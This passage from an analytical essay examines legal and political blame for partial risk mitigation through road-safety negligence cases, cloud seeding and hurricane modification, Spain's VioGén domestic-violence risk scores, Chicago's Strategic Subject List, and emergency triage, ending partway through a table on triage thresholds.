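Tindall's widow's stronger argument was that the police had made the road more dangerous by displacing Kendall, who would otherwise have gone on warning drivers. Leggatt and Burrows accepted for the first time that English law recognises such claims, under what textbook writers call the *interference principle*. Someone who knows, or ought to know, that they have deterred someone else from helping must take reasonable steps to provide the missing help. The reasoning in *Zelenko* was the same. Mrs Tindall lost because the police had no indication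 that Kendall was a rescuer as well as a victim.

That requirement spares helpers from liability for effects they could not foresee, but it also, awkwardly, favors helpers who don't ask questions. If the officers had asked Kendall what he had been doing before they arrived, their legal position would have been worse. The words "ought to know" reduce the advantage of not asking but do not remove it.

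English law may also make it easier to stop helping. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver crashed at a sharp crest where the council had once painted the word "slow" on the road, but the word had since disappeared. The judges held that the council did not owe the driver a duty to repaint it. The Coast Guard, by contrast, had to repair its light or warn ships. A court could reconcile the two decisions by saying that sailors rely on a lighthouse to plan a route, while few drivers rely on a painted word that way. An English court might well decide *Florence* the same way, because police who post a guard at a school crossing ought to know that some parents will stop walking with their children.

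### Where fear of liability is still reasonable

An outside intervener who takes reasonable care is not liable in negligence in either country, and a careless one often escapes liability too. The popular claim that the law punishes all imperfect help is therefore wrong about damages. A walking club with a properly maintained mirror should expect a legal attribution share close to zero, like the farmer's. The undertaking doctrine matters less to a risk source, which usually owes a duty of care already.

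The doctrine can still make a good measure expensive. Suppose a city's crossing guards prevent fifty accidents a year, but two others happen because a guard is missing and parents have stopped watching. If the police were careless on those two days, the city pays for both accidents, and the fifty it prevented do not reduce what it owes. This seems fair where a telephone call would have protected the children. It is harder to defend where stopping would be very expensive for the helper, because the fear of being unable to stop may discourage people from trying something new. American courts reduce this problem, at least in *Florence* and *Indian Towing*, by accepting a warning in place of continued help.

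A helper also cannot be sure in advance what a court will decide. Reliance and reasonable care depend on the facts, and juries can be unsympathetic. The jury in *Florence* rejected the city's argument that it had too few officers that morning. The law changes too. Schwartz and Appel, in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, warn that the Third Restatement widens the duties to act that courts can impose. In 1997, an English judge threw out a claim against coastguards who had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong place while children were dying of cold at sea. The Supreme Court said in *Tindall* that this decision had been wrong, even though it described the law as settled.

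Even a defendant who wins may wait years. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Indian Towing* settled only that the government could be sued. A judge did not hear the evidence until the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Indian Towing Company v. United States* (1959), and he found that the Coast Guard had not been negligent. The plaintiffs were still appealing in the Fifth Circuit's *Indian Towing Co., Inc. v. United States* (1960), nine years after an accident that cost less than $63,000. The claim in *Tindall* went through three courts and ended ten years after the crash without a trial.

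In the model, legal fees belong in c, the cost of the measure, even when a1 is zero. If the walking club has a 2% chance of being sued and a defence would cost £50,000, the expected cost is £1,000, which may well exceed the price of the mirror. Insurance can spread that cost but does not remove it. Good Samaritan statutes, which shield some volunteers from ordinary negligence claims, are partly a response to the fear of being sued.

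Winning a lawsuit does not protect anyone from other kinds of blame. The police watchdog concluded that the officers in *Tindall* had a case to answer for gross negligence manslaughter, though prosecutors declined to charge them. A disciplinary tribunal found two guilty of misconduct and the third guilty of gross misconduct. After a five-week inquest, a jury said that the police should have stayed until the gritters came. But the officers were judged as professionals who had failed to do their job. A volunteer, such as a passing motorist who put out a warning triangle and later removed it, would not have faced a tribunal.

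## Cloud seeding and hurricane modification

The judges in *Tindall* could compare the icy road after the police left with the same road before they came, but nobody can make that comparison for a storm. So people can blame cloud seeders for almost any bad weather that follows their flights, but they can rarely prove the connection in court.

### What seeding does to a cloud

Many clouds contain water that is below freezing but still liquid. Dry ice chills some of the droplets until they freeze, and silver iodide particles give them something to freeze onto. The ice crystals grow by taking water from the droplets around them, and may become heavy enough to fall as snow or rain.

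Seeding visibly clears freezing fog, but extra rain and snow are much harder to detect. The Department of Commerce's *National Weather Modification Policies and Programs* (1979) describes early mountain projects in which seeded storms seemed to produce 10 to 15% more precipitation than past records predicted. But a five-year trial in the Colorado River Basin found no significant difference between seeded and unseeded days, and a trial in Missouri found less rain in the target area. Conklin and Blount (2025), in *Bad Policy Runs Downhill*, consider it well settled that seeding increases precipitation in the long run. Even so, it is hard to tell from an average gain of 10% what seeding did to any one storm, because storms naturally vary by far more than that. A flood victim has evidence from only one day, while researchers need years of randomly chosen seeded and unseeded days to detect the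 effect.

The plan was to weaken a hurricane's wind. According to NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, aircraft were to drop silver iodide just outside the eyewall, the ring of cloud around the eye where the wind is strongest. This would strengthen the outer clouds, which would compete with the eyewall until a new one formed further out. The wind would then slow, as a spinning skater does when stretching out both arms. Damage rises so steeply with wind speed that slowing the wind by even 10% would have been worthwhile.

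### The hurricane that turned towards Georgia

Modern cloud seeding began at General Electric, where Vincent Schaefer and the Nobel prizewinner Irving Langmuir experimented with dry ice in 1946. That December, a heavy snowstorm followed one of Schaefer's flights. According to Wikipedia's *Project Stormfury*, General Electric then withdrew for legal reasons. The two scientists stayed on as advisers to a military research programme, Project Cirrus.

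On 13 October 1947 a Project Cirrus aircraft dropped about 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane that had crossed Florida and was heading out into the Atlantic. The storm turned round and hit the coast near Savannah, Georgia. Many people blamed the seeding, and some threatened to sue. Langmuir also believed that the seeding had turned the storm, which added to the blame. But the hurricane seems to have started turning before the aircraft reached it, and a storm in 1906 had followed a similar path without seeding. Even so, the government did not make another serious attempt to seed a hurricane for more than ten years.

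The next attempt, Project Stormfury, ran from 1962 to 1983 and was very cautious. According to Wikipedia, its scientists could seed a hurricane only if it had less than a 10% chance of coming near inhabited land within a day. Few storms qualified. Near the project's operating areas, there were two in 1969, one of which was too weak and disorganised to be worth seeding, and none in 1970. NOAA says the project seeded four hurricanes on eight days in all. On four of those days, the winds fell by between 10 and 30%. The most encouraging results came from Hurricane Debbie in August 1969, whose peak winds fell by 31% on one seeded day and 15% on another.

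The rule may have prevented another Savannah, but critics still blamed Stormfury's scientists for two hurricanes they had not seeded, Betsy and Fifi. In 1965 the project planned to seed Betsy but called off the flight when the storm turned towards land. Newspapers had already reported the seeding, and officials spent about two months persuading Congress and the public that it had never happened. After Fifi devastated Honduras, critics accused the United States of having made it worse. According to Morrison's *History of Weather Modification*, the government denied this on the grounds that Stormfury had seeded no hurricane since 1971. Inside Climate News' *Can Hurricanes Be Tamed?* reports that others accused the project of stealing rain from Mexico.

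### The price of having touched the storm

The results from Debbie raised the question of whether the government should seed a hurricane about to hit the coast. Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North, decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute, addressed it in *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (1972).

"The Decision to Seed Hurricanes" (1972) starts from what meteorologists believed after Hurricane Debbie was seeded in 1969. It gives a 49% chance that seeding would weaken the average hurricane, a 49% chance that it would make no difference and a 2% chance that it would make things worse. It then allows for the large natural changes in a hurricane's winds. Its example is a storm twelve hours from land that would do $100 million of damage if its peak winds stayed the same, and it estimates that damage rises with roughly the 4.4th power of wind speed. This gives five possible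 outcomes.

| Change in peak wind | Damage | Chance if seeded | Chance if left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up 32% | $335.8 million | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Up 16% | $191.1 million | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| None | $100.0 million | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| Down 16% | $46.7 million | 25.5% | 20.6% |
| Down 34% | $16.3 million | 17.2% | 5.4% |

Multiplying each damage figure by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $116 million for the unseeded storm and about $94 million for the seeded storm, including $250,000 for the seeding itself. Seeding would therefore reduce the expected loss by about $22 million, or 19%.

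But the same table gives an 18% chance that a seeded hurricane's winds will strengthen before it reaches land, compared with 26% for an unseeded one. That difference would be little comfort to a family who lost their house in a seeded hurricane. They would know that government aircraft had flown into the storm the day before, and no scientist could tell them whether their loss was residual harm or was caused by the seeding.

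Howard, Matheson and North represented the government's responsibility for a seeded storm as a *government responsibility cost*, an extra penalty added to the damage the storm does. A penalty of 30%, for example, means that officials consider $100 million of damage from a seeded storm as bad as $130 million from an unseeded one. For illustration, they added 50% to the damage if the wind rose by 32%, 30% if it rose by 16%, 5% if it stayed the same, and nothing if it fell.

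These penalties raise the expected cost of seeding to about $111 million. Seeding is still the better choice, but by only $5 million, so the responsibility cost removes about three-quarters of the benefit. If every penalty were about 30% larger (roughly 65%, 39% and 6.5%), the advantage would disappear. A flat penalty of 23% on all damage from a seeded storm would also eliminate it. That is close to the penalty the attribution-share model gives for any measure that removes a fifth of the harm.

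It is debatable whether officials should count such a cost. Replacing a roof costs the same whether or not the storm was seeded. Part of the penalty might represent real losses, such as legal fees or lasting distrust of government scientists. Part might represent unfairness, if seeding could shift a hurricane from New Orleans to Houston, although the calculation covers only changes in wind. The rest is the discomfort of being blamed, and a government that declines to seed to avoid that discomfort is accepting $22 million of other people's losses. Klima (2011) quotes the paper's warning that seeding would impose a "great responsibility" on policymakers, and points out that an unseeded hurricane is a random natural event that raises no such issue.

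However, people might eventually have been blamed for not seeding. Resources' *Hurricane Modification*, written soon after Stormfury seeded Hurricane Ginger in 1971, predicted that once seeding was shown to work, scientants would find it very hard to resist demands from Congress and the public to use it. The Department of Commerce asked who would be accountable for a decision *not* to weaken a dangerous hurricane if a method existed. A responsibility cost for inaction would count in favour of seeding. Nobody assigned one in the 1970s, most likely because nobody knew whether seeding worked.

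Seeding probably did not weaken hurricanes. Observations in the 1980s showed that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for the method, and that unseeded hurricanes often form a new outer eyewall naturally, which may well be why Debbie weakened. If seeding had no effect, the expected damage would have been $116 million with or without it, and the illustrative penalties would have added an expected $23 million in blame for each storm seeded. The caution that looked excessive in 1972 turned out to give up little benefit, but this was luck, since the people who insisted on it after 1947 did not know that the method would fail.

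### Sixteen lawsuits and no damages

Charles Hatfield, a travelling rainmaker, faced the same problem in San Diego long before anyone used silver iodide. During a drought, the city agreed to pay him $10,000 to make it rain. He released chemical fumes into the air, and in January 1916 torrential rain washed out a dam, killing people and wrecking property. According to *Playing God* (Baskin, 2025), Hatfield could either take credit for the rain and collect his fee, or avoid responsibility for the damage and forgo the fee. He tried to avoid responsibility but sued for the money anyway. People who had lost property sued the city for a total of almost $1 million, but the courts rejected their claims on the grounds that the rain was an act of God.

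Later plaintiffs did little better. Conklin and Blount explain that to win damages, a plaintiff must show that the seeding changed the weather, that the change caused the damage, and that the damage would not have happened otherwise. The third requirement is nearly impossible to prove when the storm was already on its way. Victims of the Yuba City flood of December 1955, which killed dozens of people in northern California, blamed a programme that seeded clouds to increase mountain snow. They lost in 1964 because they could not prove that the seeding had caused the flood. A Michigan landowner lost in 1974 because the testimony did not establish that any seeding material had reached the property.

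The worst disaster associated with cloud seeding was a flash flood in Rapid City, South Dakota, in June 1972, which killed 238 people and did $160 million of damage. A contractor for the federal Bureau of Reclamation had seeded clouds in the area beforehand. In *Lunsford v. United States*, survivors alleged that the contractor had been careless to seed in such threatening weather. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to strike out the government's claim of immunity, and the case ended because the plaintiffs could not bring it as a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of all the victims. No court decided whether the seeding had added to the flood. Conklin and Blount nevertheless write that the seeding "resulted in" the flood, although much of their article is about how hard it is to prove that seeding caused particular weather.

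By 1979 the Department of Commerce had counted 16 American lawsuits over cloud seeding. No plaintiff had proved the causal link needed to win damages.

A group of Texas cattle ranchers sued a company that was seeding clouds to prevent hail, saying that its flights were destroying clouds that would have rained on their land. In 1958 an appeal court held that a landowner is entitled to "such precipitation as Nature deigns to bestow" and found ample evidence that the flights had destroyed clouds over the ranches. It granted a temporary injunction against the seeding, but only in the sky directly above the ranchers' land.

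Causation was easier to prove here partly because witnesses could see a cloud disappear, whereas nobody can see that a flood is 10% worse than it would have been. The case is still an exception. Decades later, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found no credible scientific evidence that anyone can suppress hail. This suggests that a court may accept a causal claim on weaker evidence than a meteorologist would, though it does not show that the ranchers were wrong about their rain.

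Other requests for an injunction failed, including one in 1950 by the owners of a holiday resort who wanted to stop New York City from seeding clouds to fill its reservoirs. The judge weighed the city's need for water against what he considered speculative harm to the resort, and let the city continue. This matters for partial mitigation because a court deciding whether to stop a programme can consider everyone it helps, which a court awarding damages for carelessness generally does not.

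The difficulty of proving causation also has a drawback. In Kansas, seeding to suppress hail seems to have increased flood losses on crops and reduced sorghum yields in counties downwind. If so, some farmers are worse off every year, but none of them can show which part of a bad harvest came from the seeding. Seeders are not held liable for these losses, so under the model's assumptions they will seed too much. The Department of Commerce expected pressure for change once the science improved. Courts might make seeders prove that they had *not* caused the damage, and legislatures might set up insurance that paid victims without a trial. Seeders therefore have a reason not to seek better evidence that their method works, since it could also be used to hold them liable.

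### Rainmaker and the Texas floods

On 4 July 2025 flash floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, most of them in Kerr County. Two days earlier the start-up Rainmaker had seeded clouds near Runge, more than 100 miles to the south-east, as part of a programme to bring rain to dry farmland. Social media users found this out within hours. Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, publicly questioned the company's role, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, announced a bill to make weather modification a felony. Rainmaker's chief executive, Augustus Doricko, spent the following days giving interviews to explain what the company had done.

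The evidence strongly favoured Rainmaker. Its aircraft had released about 70 grams of silver iodide into two small clouds, which broke up within a few hours, a hundred miles from the flood. Its meteorologists then saw very moist air approaching and suspended operations two days before the flood. That moisture came partly from the remains of Tropical Storm Barry, and forecasters had warned of heavy rain. Seeding can at most make a cloud drop somewhat more of the water it already holds, so it cannot supply the water for a regional flood.

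Rainmaker was trying to relieve a drought, and people accused it of creating a new danger, not of relieving the drought too little. The vaccine experiments suggest that people find this much harder to forgive than a failure to prevent harm, such as the crash that the walking club's mirror did not prevent. It is fair to ask anyone who seeds clouds shortly before a flood whether the seeding caused it. But the answer was available within days, and many accusers did not wait for it or did not accept it.

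### Bans and the limits of blame

Opponents of seeding have never depended on the courts. Conklin and Blount note that in earlier decades some destroyed radar dishes and shot at aircraft. More recently, opponents have turned to state legislatures. In March 2024 the Tennessee Senate passed a bill against releasing chemicals into the air to affect the weather, and the governor signed it that spring. Florida and Louisiana passed their own bans in June 2025. Violating Florida's ban is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

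All three bans came before the Texas floods, so anger at Rainmaker cannot explain them. Much of the support came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft vapour trails are chemicals sprayed in secret. Their argument was mostly not about conventional cloud seeding. The bans also had little effect on the industry at first, because most American seeding takes place in the West, where farmers, reservoir operators and ski resorts want the water. Utah's legislature greatly increased the state's seeding budget in 2023. People who can see a benefit from seeding seem more willing to accept the uncertainty.

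Political blame seems to have restricted weather modification more than judges have. In more than a century, courts have issued a few narrow orders, and no award of damages is known up to 1979. Politics kept scientists away from hurricanes for a decade after 1947, limited Stormfury to storms far out at sea, and led at least three states to make seeding a crime.

Courts can deter people even if they never award damages, because people can't be sure they never will. General Electric withdrew from seeding because it feared lawsuits, and the same fear persisted around hurricane seeding for decades. Inside Climate News was still warning of enormous potential liability when scientists proposed a new method of weakening hurricanes. But neither blame nor law finally ended hurricane seeding. According to the National Academies, all work on modifying hurricanes stopped in 1980, when the physical case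 for it was already failing.

Blame may have delayed the discovery that unseeded hurricanes were changing in the same way as seeded ones. If Stormfury's scientists had been free to seed more storms, they might have noticed this sooner. But they would also have seeded some storms that went on to kill people, and the reactions to Hurricanes Betsy and Fifi suggest that Congress would soon have stopped them.

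## Police risk scores and the people they miss

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. The estimate stays on file, so if he kills her, her family and others can see how much danger the police thought she was in. Sometimes the police had thought there was little or none. People who blamed Stormfury for a hurricane had no similar record of its scientists calling that storm harmless.

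### How VioGén rates a case

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and answers 35 questions on a computer, such as whether the man used a weapon, whether he is jealous or suicidal, and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer is not supposed to read the questions out to her. Estévez Mendoza explains in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* that the answers should also draw on witnesses, doctors and anyone else who knows the case. The software weights the answers and assigns one of five risk levels: negligible (in Spanish *no apreciado*, or "not detected"), low, medium, high or extreme.

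The level determines what the police do next. Women at the lower levels mostly get follow-up calls, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. At the higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home, offer her shelter and track the man's movements. At the extreme level, they guard her around the clock. The judge who decides whether to grant a protection order also sees the rating.

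Officers can raise the risk level that VioGén assigns but cannot lower it. A 2014 study, described in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), found that they kept the computer's rating in 95% of cases. This is weaker evidence than critics suggest that the police have handed the decision to a machine, because officers who thought a rating was too high had to keep it.

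Still, a low rating can do harm of its own. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and VioGén rated her risk as low. She won a restraining order, which he largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the beating, her husband stabbed her to death. If that answer was typical, the rating gave other people a reason not to help. A woman in that position could be worse off than if nobody had rated her, and the undertaking doctrine makes careless helpers liable for that kind of harm.

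### Has it reduced violence?

The Spanish government says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. A 2019 study, whose authors included one of VioGén's creators, found that 13.6% of women with police protection suffered another attack, compared with 38.7% of those without it (reported in Molina Sánchez, *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, 2026).

Protection probably helps, but these figures may exaggerate how much. The study's sample was limited because researchers can't ethically withhold protection from women in danger, and the women who went without it may have differed in other ways. Police also learn only about reported attacks, and a woman they have let down once may not call them again.

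It is even less clear how much of the credit belongs to the score. Spain had introduced protection orders and special courts only a few years before VioGén, so they may have contributed too. Patrols might also work just as well if experienced officers chose where to send them. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said that nobody has good answers about how police use the tool. The interior ministry has refused to let outsiders audit it.

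The score is still informative. The 2019 study found that repeat violence rose with each risk level, even though women at the higher levels had more protection.

| Level | Next routine review under the 2019 rules | Women attacked again despite protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 90 days | 8.9% |
| Low | 60 days | 14.5% |
| Medium | 30 days | 18.7% |
| High | 7 days | 22.4% |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 29.7% |

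The real differences in danger are probably larger than the table suggests. If police guard a woman day and night and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez point out in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* (2023) that this makes it impossible to count the tool's correct predictions exactly.

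### Why a low score cannot mean no risk

By 2024 Spanish police had used VioGén to assess about 814,000 women, and partners or former partners had since killed at least 247 of them. The ministry would not disclose their risk ratings, so The New York Times reviewed reports from a judicial agency, which gave ratings for 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk.

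The score rated more than half of these women as being in little danger, but that does not make it worse than useless, because VioGén puts most women in its two lowest levels (83% of those with active cases in 2024). A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It starts with 100,000 women and the same overall death rate, 0.03%, so 30 of them are killed. It then divides those 30 deaths in the proportion that the New York Times found.

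| | Negligible or low | Medium or higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 83,000 | 17,000 |
| Killed | 17 | 13 |
| Chance of being killed | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 1,300 |

A woman in the higher group is nearly four times as likely to be killed, but most of the deaths are in the lower group because it is much bigger. If the score had no predictive value, about 25 of the 30 deaths would be in the lower group.

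The ratio is only approximate because the calculation mixes figures from different years. The ministry also objects to judging VioGén by such deaths, because some happened more than a year after the first assessment and some women were killed by a different partner. Its developers add that they designed the score to predict new assaults, not murders, which are much rarer. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less reassuring to women whose protection depends on the score.

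Some victims' groups argue that no woman who reports her partner should get a low rating, because reporting him is itself dangerous. But giving them all a higher rating would take a lot of police. Even if close protection always worked, officers would have to give it to about 4,900 women in the lower group to save one life. In some provinces a single officer already looks after more than 100 women. If the police spread the same patrols over everyone, they would have to take some away from the women in the higher group.

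### The €180,000 judgment

On 17 September 2016, Stefany González Escarramán, 26, went to a Guardia Civil post near Seville with a medical report of her injuries and asked for a protection order against her husband. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused the order, citing the couple's conflicting accounts, the husband's lack of a criminal record and the police rating. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their two children.

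In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears claims against Spanish ministries, ordered the interior ministry to pay the victim's family €180,000. Each of her children received €70,000 and each of her parents €20,000, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family*.

The court found the police at fault. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, quotes the judgment at length. The judges did not rule on the refusal of the protection order, because claims of judicial error must follow a separate procedure. They accepted that the officers had filled in the forms and informed González of her rights, but found that the resulting risk rating was inadequate and that there was no serious follow-up.

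They took the details from dissenting members of the Council of State, which advises the government and whose majority had recommended rejecting the claim. The dissenters found no sign that officers had looked for witnesses, although the husband's mother had seen the attack. The officers also had not looked into González's account that her husband had tried to kill his first wife in the Dominican Republic. On 22 September he walked into a council office while staff were interviewing González, who turned pale and could hardly speak. The office was in touch with the Guardia Civil on 10 October, six days before her death, but the rating did not change.

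These are good reasons for holding the police liable, but the dissenters also gave a bad one, that the murder itself conclusively proved the rating wrong. By that reasoning, all 17 deaths in the lower group above would prove rating errors, even if every officer had investigated thoroughly and every estimate had been accurate. A death is a reason to check how the police reached a rating, but only the evidence they had, or should have had, can show that the rating was careless.

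Nobody outside the ministry can say whether the software was also at fault, because the ministry has not published how the software weights the answers. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez argue that this did not affect the result, since the ministry is responsible for both the software and the officers. The officers could not blame the algorithm either, because they had the power to raise the rating.

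The court described the state's liability as "direct and objective" and said it can arise even when a public service has worked normally. Taken literally, this is strict liability, and the state would owe money for many of the 247 deaths. Spanish courts have not gone that far. According to García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, this was the first time a Spanish court had found the state liable in such a case without pressure from an international body. Molina Sánchez thinks the state owes nothing if it acted properly and a man attacked again anyway.

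The family had asked for about €376,000. The court awarded less than half, partly because the police were only an indirect cause of the death and partly because it rejected some of the claimed losses. Even if the ministry had paid €180,000 for each of the 247 women, the total would have been about €44 million over 17 years. That sum is unlikely to make a government give up a system it believes has prevented thousands of attacks.

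Molina Sánchez suggests a more systematic way to set the damages. Nobody can prove that protection would have saved a particular woman, so the state would pay for her lost chance of avoiding another attack. The 2019 study implies that attacks are 2.85 times as common without protection. At the high risk level, 22.4% of protected women were attacked again, so she estimates that 63.8% would have been attacked again without protection. The difference is 41.4 percentage points, so the state would pay 41.4% of full damages.

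The idea is sensible, but the estimate is uncertain because nobody has observed the 63.8%, which assumes that protection works equally well at every risk level. The estimate also seems too low for a woman who has already been attacked. On the same figures, about 64 of every 100 unprotected women at the high level would suffer another attack, and protection would have spared 41 of those 64, so the chance that it would have spared her is about 65%. The study also counted all repeat attacks, and protection may be better or worse at preventing murders.

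### Later killings and a newer version

VioGén has changed several times, often after a death. In February 2018 Itziar Prats reported threats from her husband, and VioGén rated the risk as low. That September he killed their daughters, who were six and two. The Council of State later found a chain of errors by the software, the police and the courts, and stressed that officers had used an old version of VioGén although a newer one existed. So each improvement to a partial mitigation can make it look negligent to keep using the previous version. That judgment is reasonable if switching is easy, but it could make an agency reluctant to publish an improvement before every police station has it.

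In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation to estimate the risk of murder. It can raise the rating automatically, and the number of women at the high level almost doubled. Molina Sánchez cites a study in which the new scale identified 84% of the most serious cases. Even at that rate, it would miss about 5 of the 30 women mentioned above.

A later version, VioGén-2, came with new rules in 2025 that combined several earlier sets of instructions. Officers now repeat the initial assessment after any new incident. The BBC reported that the ministry would also abolish the negligible level, and a 2026 article in The Olive Press lists only the other four. A judge may be less ready to refuse a protection order when the risk is recorded as "low" rather than "not detected", though renaming a level does not by itself make anyone safer.

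The killings have continued. In January 2025 a woman called Lina told police in Benalmádena, on the south coast, that her former partner was threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested him. The medium rating gave officers 30 days to contact her again, so they could have followed the rules and still not have spoken to her before she died. A high rating would have given them a week. People attacked the judge on social media. A senior police officer in Malaga admitted that something had gone wrong with the assessment, but said the only guilty party was the killer.

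On 4 January 2026 a 38-year-old woman was found dead in Quesada, Jaén province, and police arrested her former partner. *Quesada killing puts VioGén 'low risk' rating under scrutiny* (Williamson, 2026) says she reportedly had a low risk rating and an active restraining order. If so, a higher rating might have brought more patrols, but the police and courts had not simply dismissed the danger.

In April 2026 a man in Córdoba killed his former wife, Tulia Ester, with a machete, hours before they were due in court. She had reported him that weekend. The Olive Press said that her death raised concerns about VioGén, although its article does not give her risk rating. It also noted that men had killed more than 1,000 people since 2007 "despite this system". Most of those victims were never in the system. Up to 2024 the ministry counted 990 women killed by partners or former partners, and 743 of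 them had never been reported to the police as victims. Those 743 deaths should not be counted against VioGén, because it had no chance to assess the women's risk.

### What a state owes if it does not assess

The Spanish state did not create the violence, so it is an outside intervener. An outside intervener can usually avoid liability by not intervening, but whether a government can do the same depends on the country.

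In the United States, the Constitution mostly does not make the state liable for failing to protect someone it knows is in danger. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had recorded signs for months that a father was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua. They once took the boy into temporary custody but returned him, and the father later beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits what the state may do to people but does not require it to protect them from each other. The court reasoned that returning Joshua left him no worse off than if the county had never acted. The judges in *Tindall* used the same comparison.

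In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Jessica Gonzales had no constitutional right to have the police enforce a restraining order against her husband. Colorado law said that police "shall" arrest anyone who breaks such an order. When he took their three daughters, she asked the police for help repeatedly that evening and night. They did nothing, and he killed the girls. The Constitution does require police to protect some people, mainly those in custody, and state law may impose other duties. Otherwise, an American police force faces little risk of constitutional liability for assessing people badly or not assessing them at all.

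The law is different for European states. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. Like the English rule in *Tindall*, this test left the police some reason to avoid learning about risks.

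In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), police had banned a violent husband from the family home, but he went to his son's school and shot the boy dead. The European Court of Human Rights held that authorities who receive a report of domestic violence must carry out their own thorough assessment of the risk, including the risk to children, and said that standard checklists can help. The Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, also requires states to assess the risk of death and of further violence.

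Neither duty imposes strict liability. The court found no violation of the right to life in either case, though in *Kurt* the judges split ten to seven. A state has a good defence if it assessed the risk carefully but got it wrong, but not if it never assessed the risk. In the model, *Kurt* raises a0, the share of the harm that a party expects to bear if it does nothing, which removes much of the legal reward for inaction.

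Spain was held liable over a shooting that took place in 2003, four years before VioGén existed. A man shot his seven-year-old daughter, Andrea, whose mother, Ángela González Carreño, had made 51 complaints about him, according to La Marea's *El caso de Ángela González muestra que la violencia de género puede …*. Spanish authorities rejected the mother's claims until a United Nations committee found that Spain had violated her rights. The Supreme Court then ruled in her favour in *Sentencia núm. 1263/2018* (2018). Abolishing VioGén would therefore not free the ministry from such claims, and would make it harder to show that officers had taken a report seriously.

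### Chicago's list

Police in Chicago started using a different kind of score in 2013. Their Strategic Subject List ranked people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, studied an early version with 426 names. Only 3 of the 405 people murdered in the city over the following year were on it.

The list did identify people in danger. Three of the 426 people on it were murdered, nearly 50 times the rate for the whole city. As with VioGén, though, most victims came from the much larger group that the tool rated as lower risk. The more serious finding was that being on the list did not make people safer. They were just as likely to be shot as similar people who were not on it, and more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

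Being on the list could also be dangerous. Matt Stroud's *Heat Listed* (2021), an article in The Verge, tells the story of Robert McDaniel, who had no record of violence when police visited him in 2013 to warn him that they were watching him. McDaniel says that the visits made his neighbours suspect he was an informer, and that this is why he was later shot, twice. If he is right, the list created a new victim, as a vaccine does when it kills a child. A high VioGén rating may wrongly restrict an accused man, but the woman whose risk it rates gets more protection.

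Chicago's police dropped the list in late 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised the list's unreliable scores and its use of arrests that had never led to a conviction. In 2024, after men had killed three women in Spain within 24 hours, the country's interior minister said he still had "absolute confidence" in VioGén.

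## Medical triage tools

In May 2010 a stranger hit 26-year-old Michael Darnley on the head in south London. A friend drove him to the emergency department at Mayday Hospital in Croydon, where both men told the receptionist that Darnley was really unwell and needed urgent attention. She said he would have to wait up to four or five hours. When he told her he felt about to collapse, she said that if he did, staff would treat him as an emergency. She did not mention that a nurse normally saw patients with head injuries within 30 minutes. He went home after 19 minutes and collapsed within the hour. Surgeons operated at one in the morning, too late to prevent permanent brain damage.

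In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the NHS trust that ran the hospital liable, after two lower courts had rejected the patient's claim. The trust's only fault was giving him a misleading waiting time. The trial judge found that his symptoms had not called for special priority and that leaving him unseen for 19 minutes was not negligent. The trust owed him a duty of care once the receptionist had booked him in, and that duty covered what any of its staff told him, although the court expected the receptionist to have only the skill of a competent receptionist. His decision to leave did not defeat the claim, because some people who expect to wait five hours will foreseeably give up. He would have stayed, and recovered almost fully, if she had told him that a triage nurse would see him sooner.

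Judges in the court below feared that liability would lead hospitals to tell patients nothing about waiting times. Lord Lloyd-Jones, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, thought this fear overstated, since patients would still have to prove carelessness and causation. He also said it was reasonable to require hospitals to tell such patients about the nurse, if only in a leaflet or on a notice. Unlike the walking club, which owes drivers nothing until it acts, a hospital owes a duty to every patient it books in, so it cannot count on avoiding liability by keeping quiet.

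### One tool at two thresholds

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A triage tool can *under-triage*, by telling someone with an emergency to wait, or *over-triage*, by sending someone to hospital who could have stayed at home. If the tool gives each patient a risk score, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which it sends people to hospital. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

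Suppose that 10,000 people consult an invented tool and 200 of them have an emergency.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 190 | 160 |
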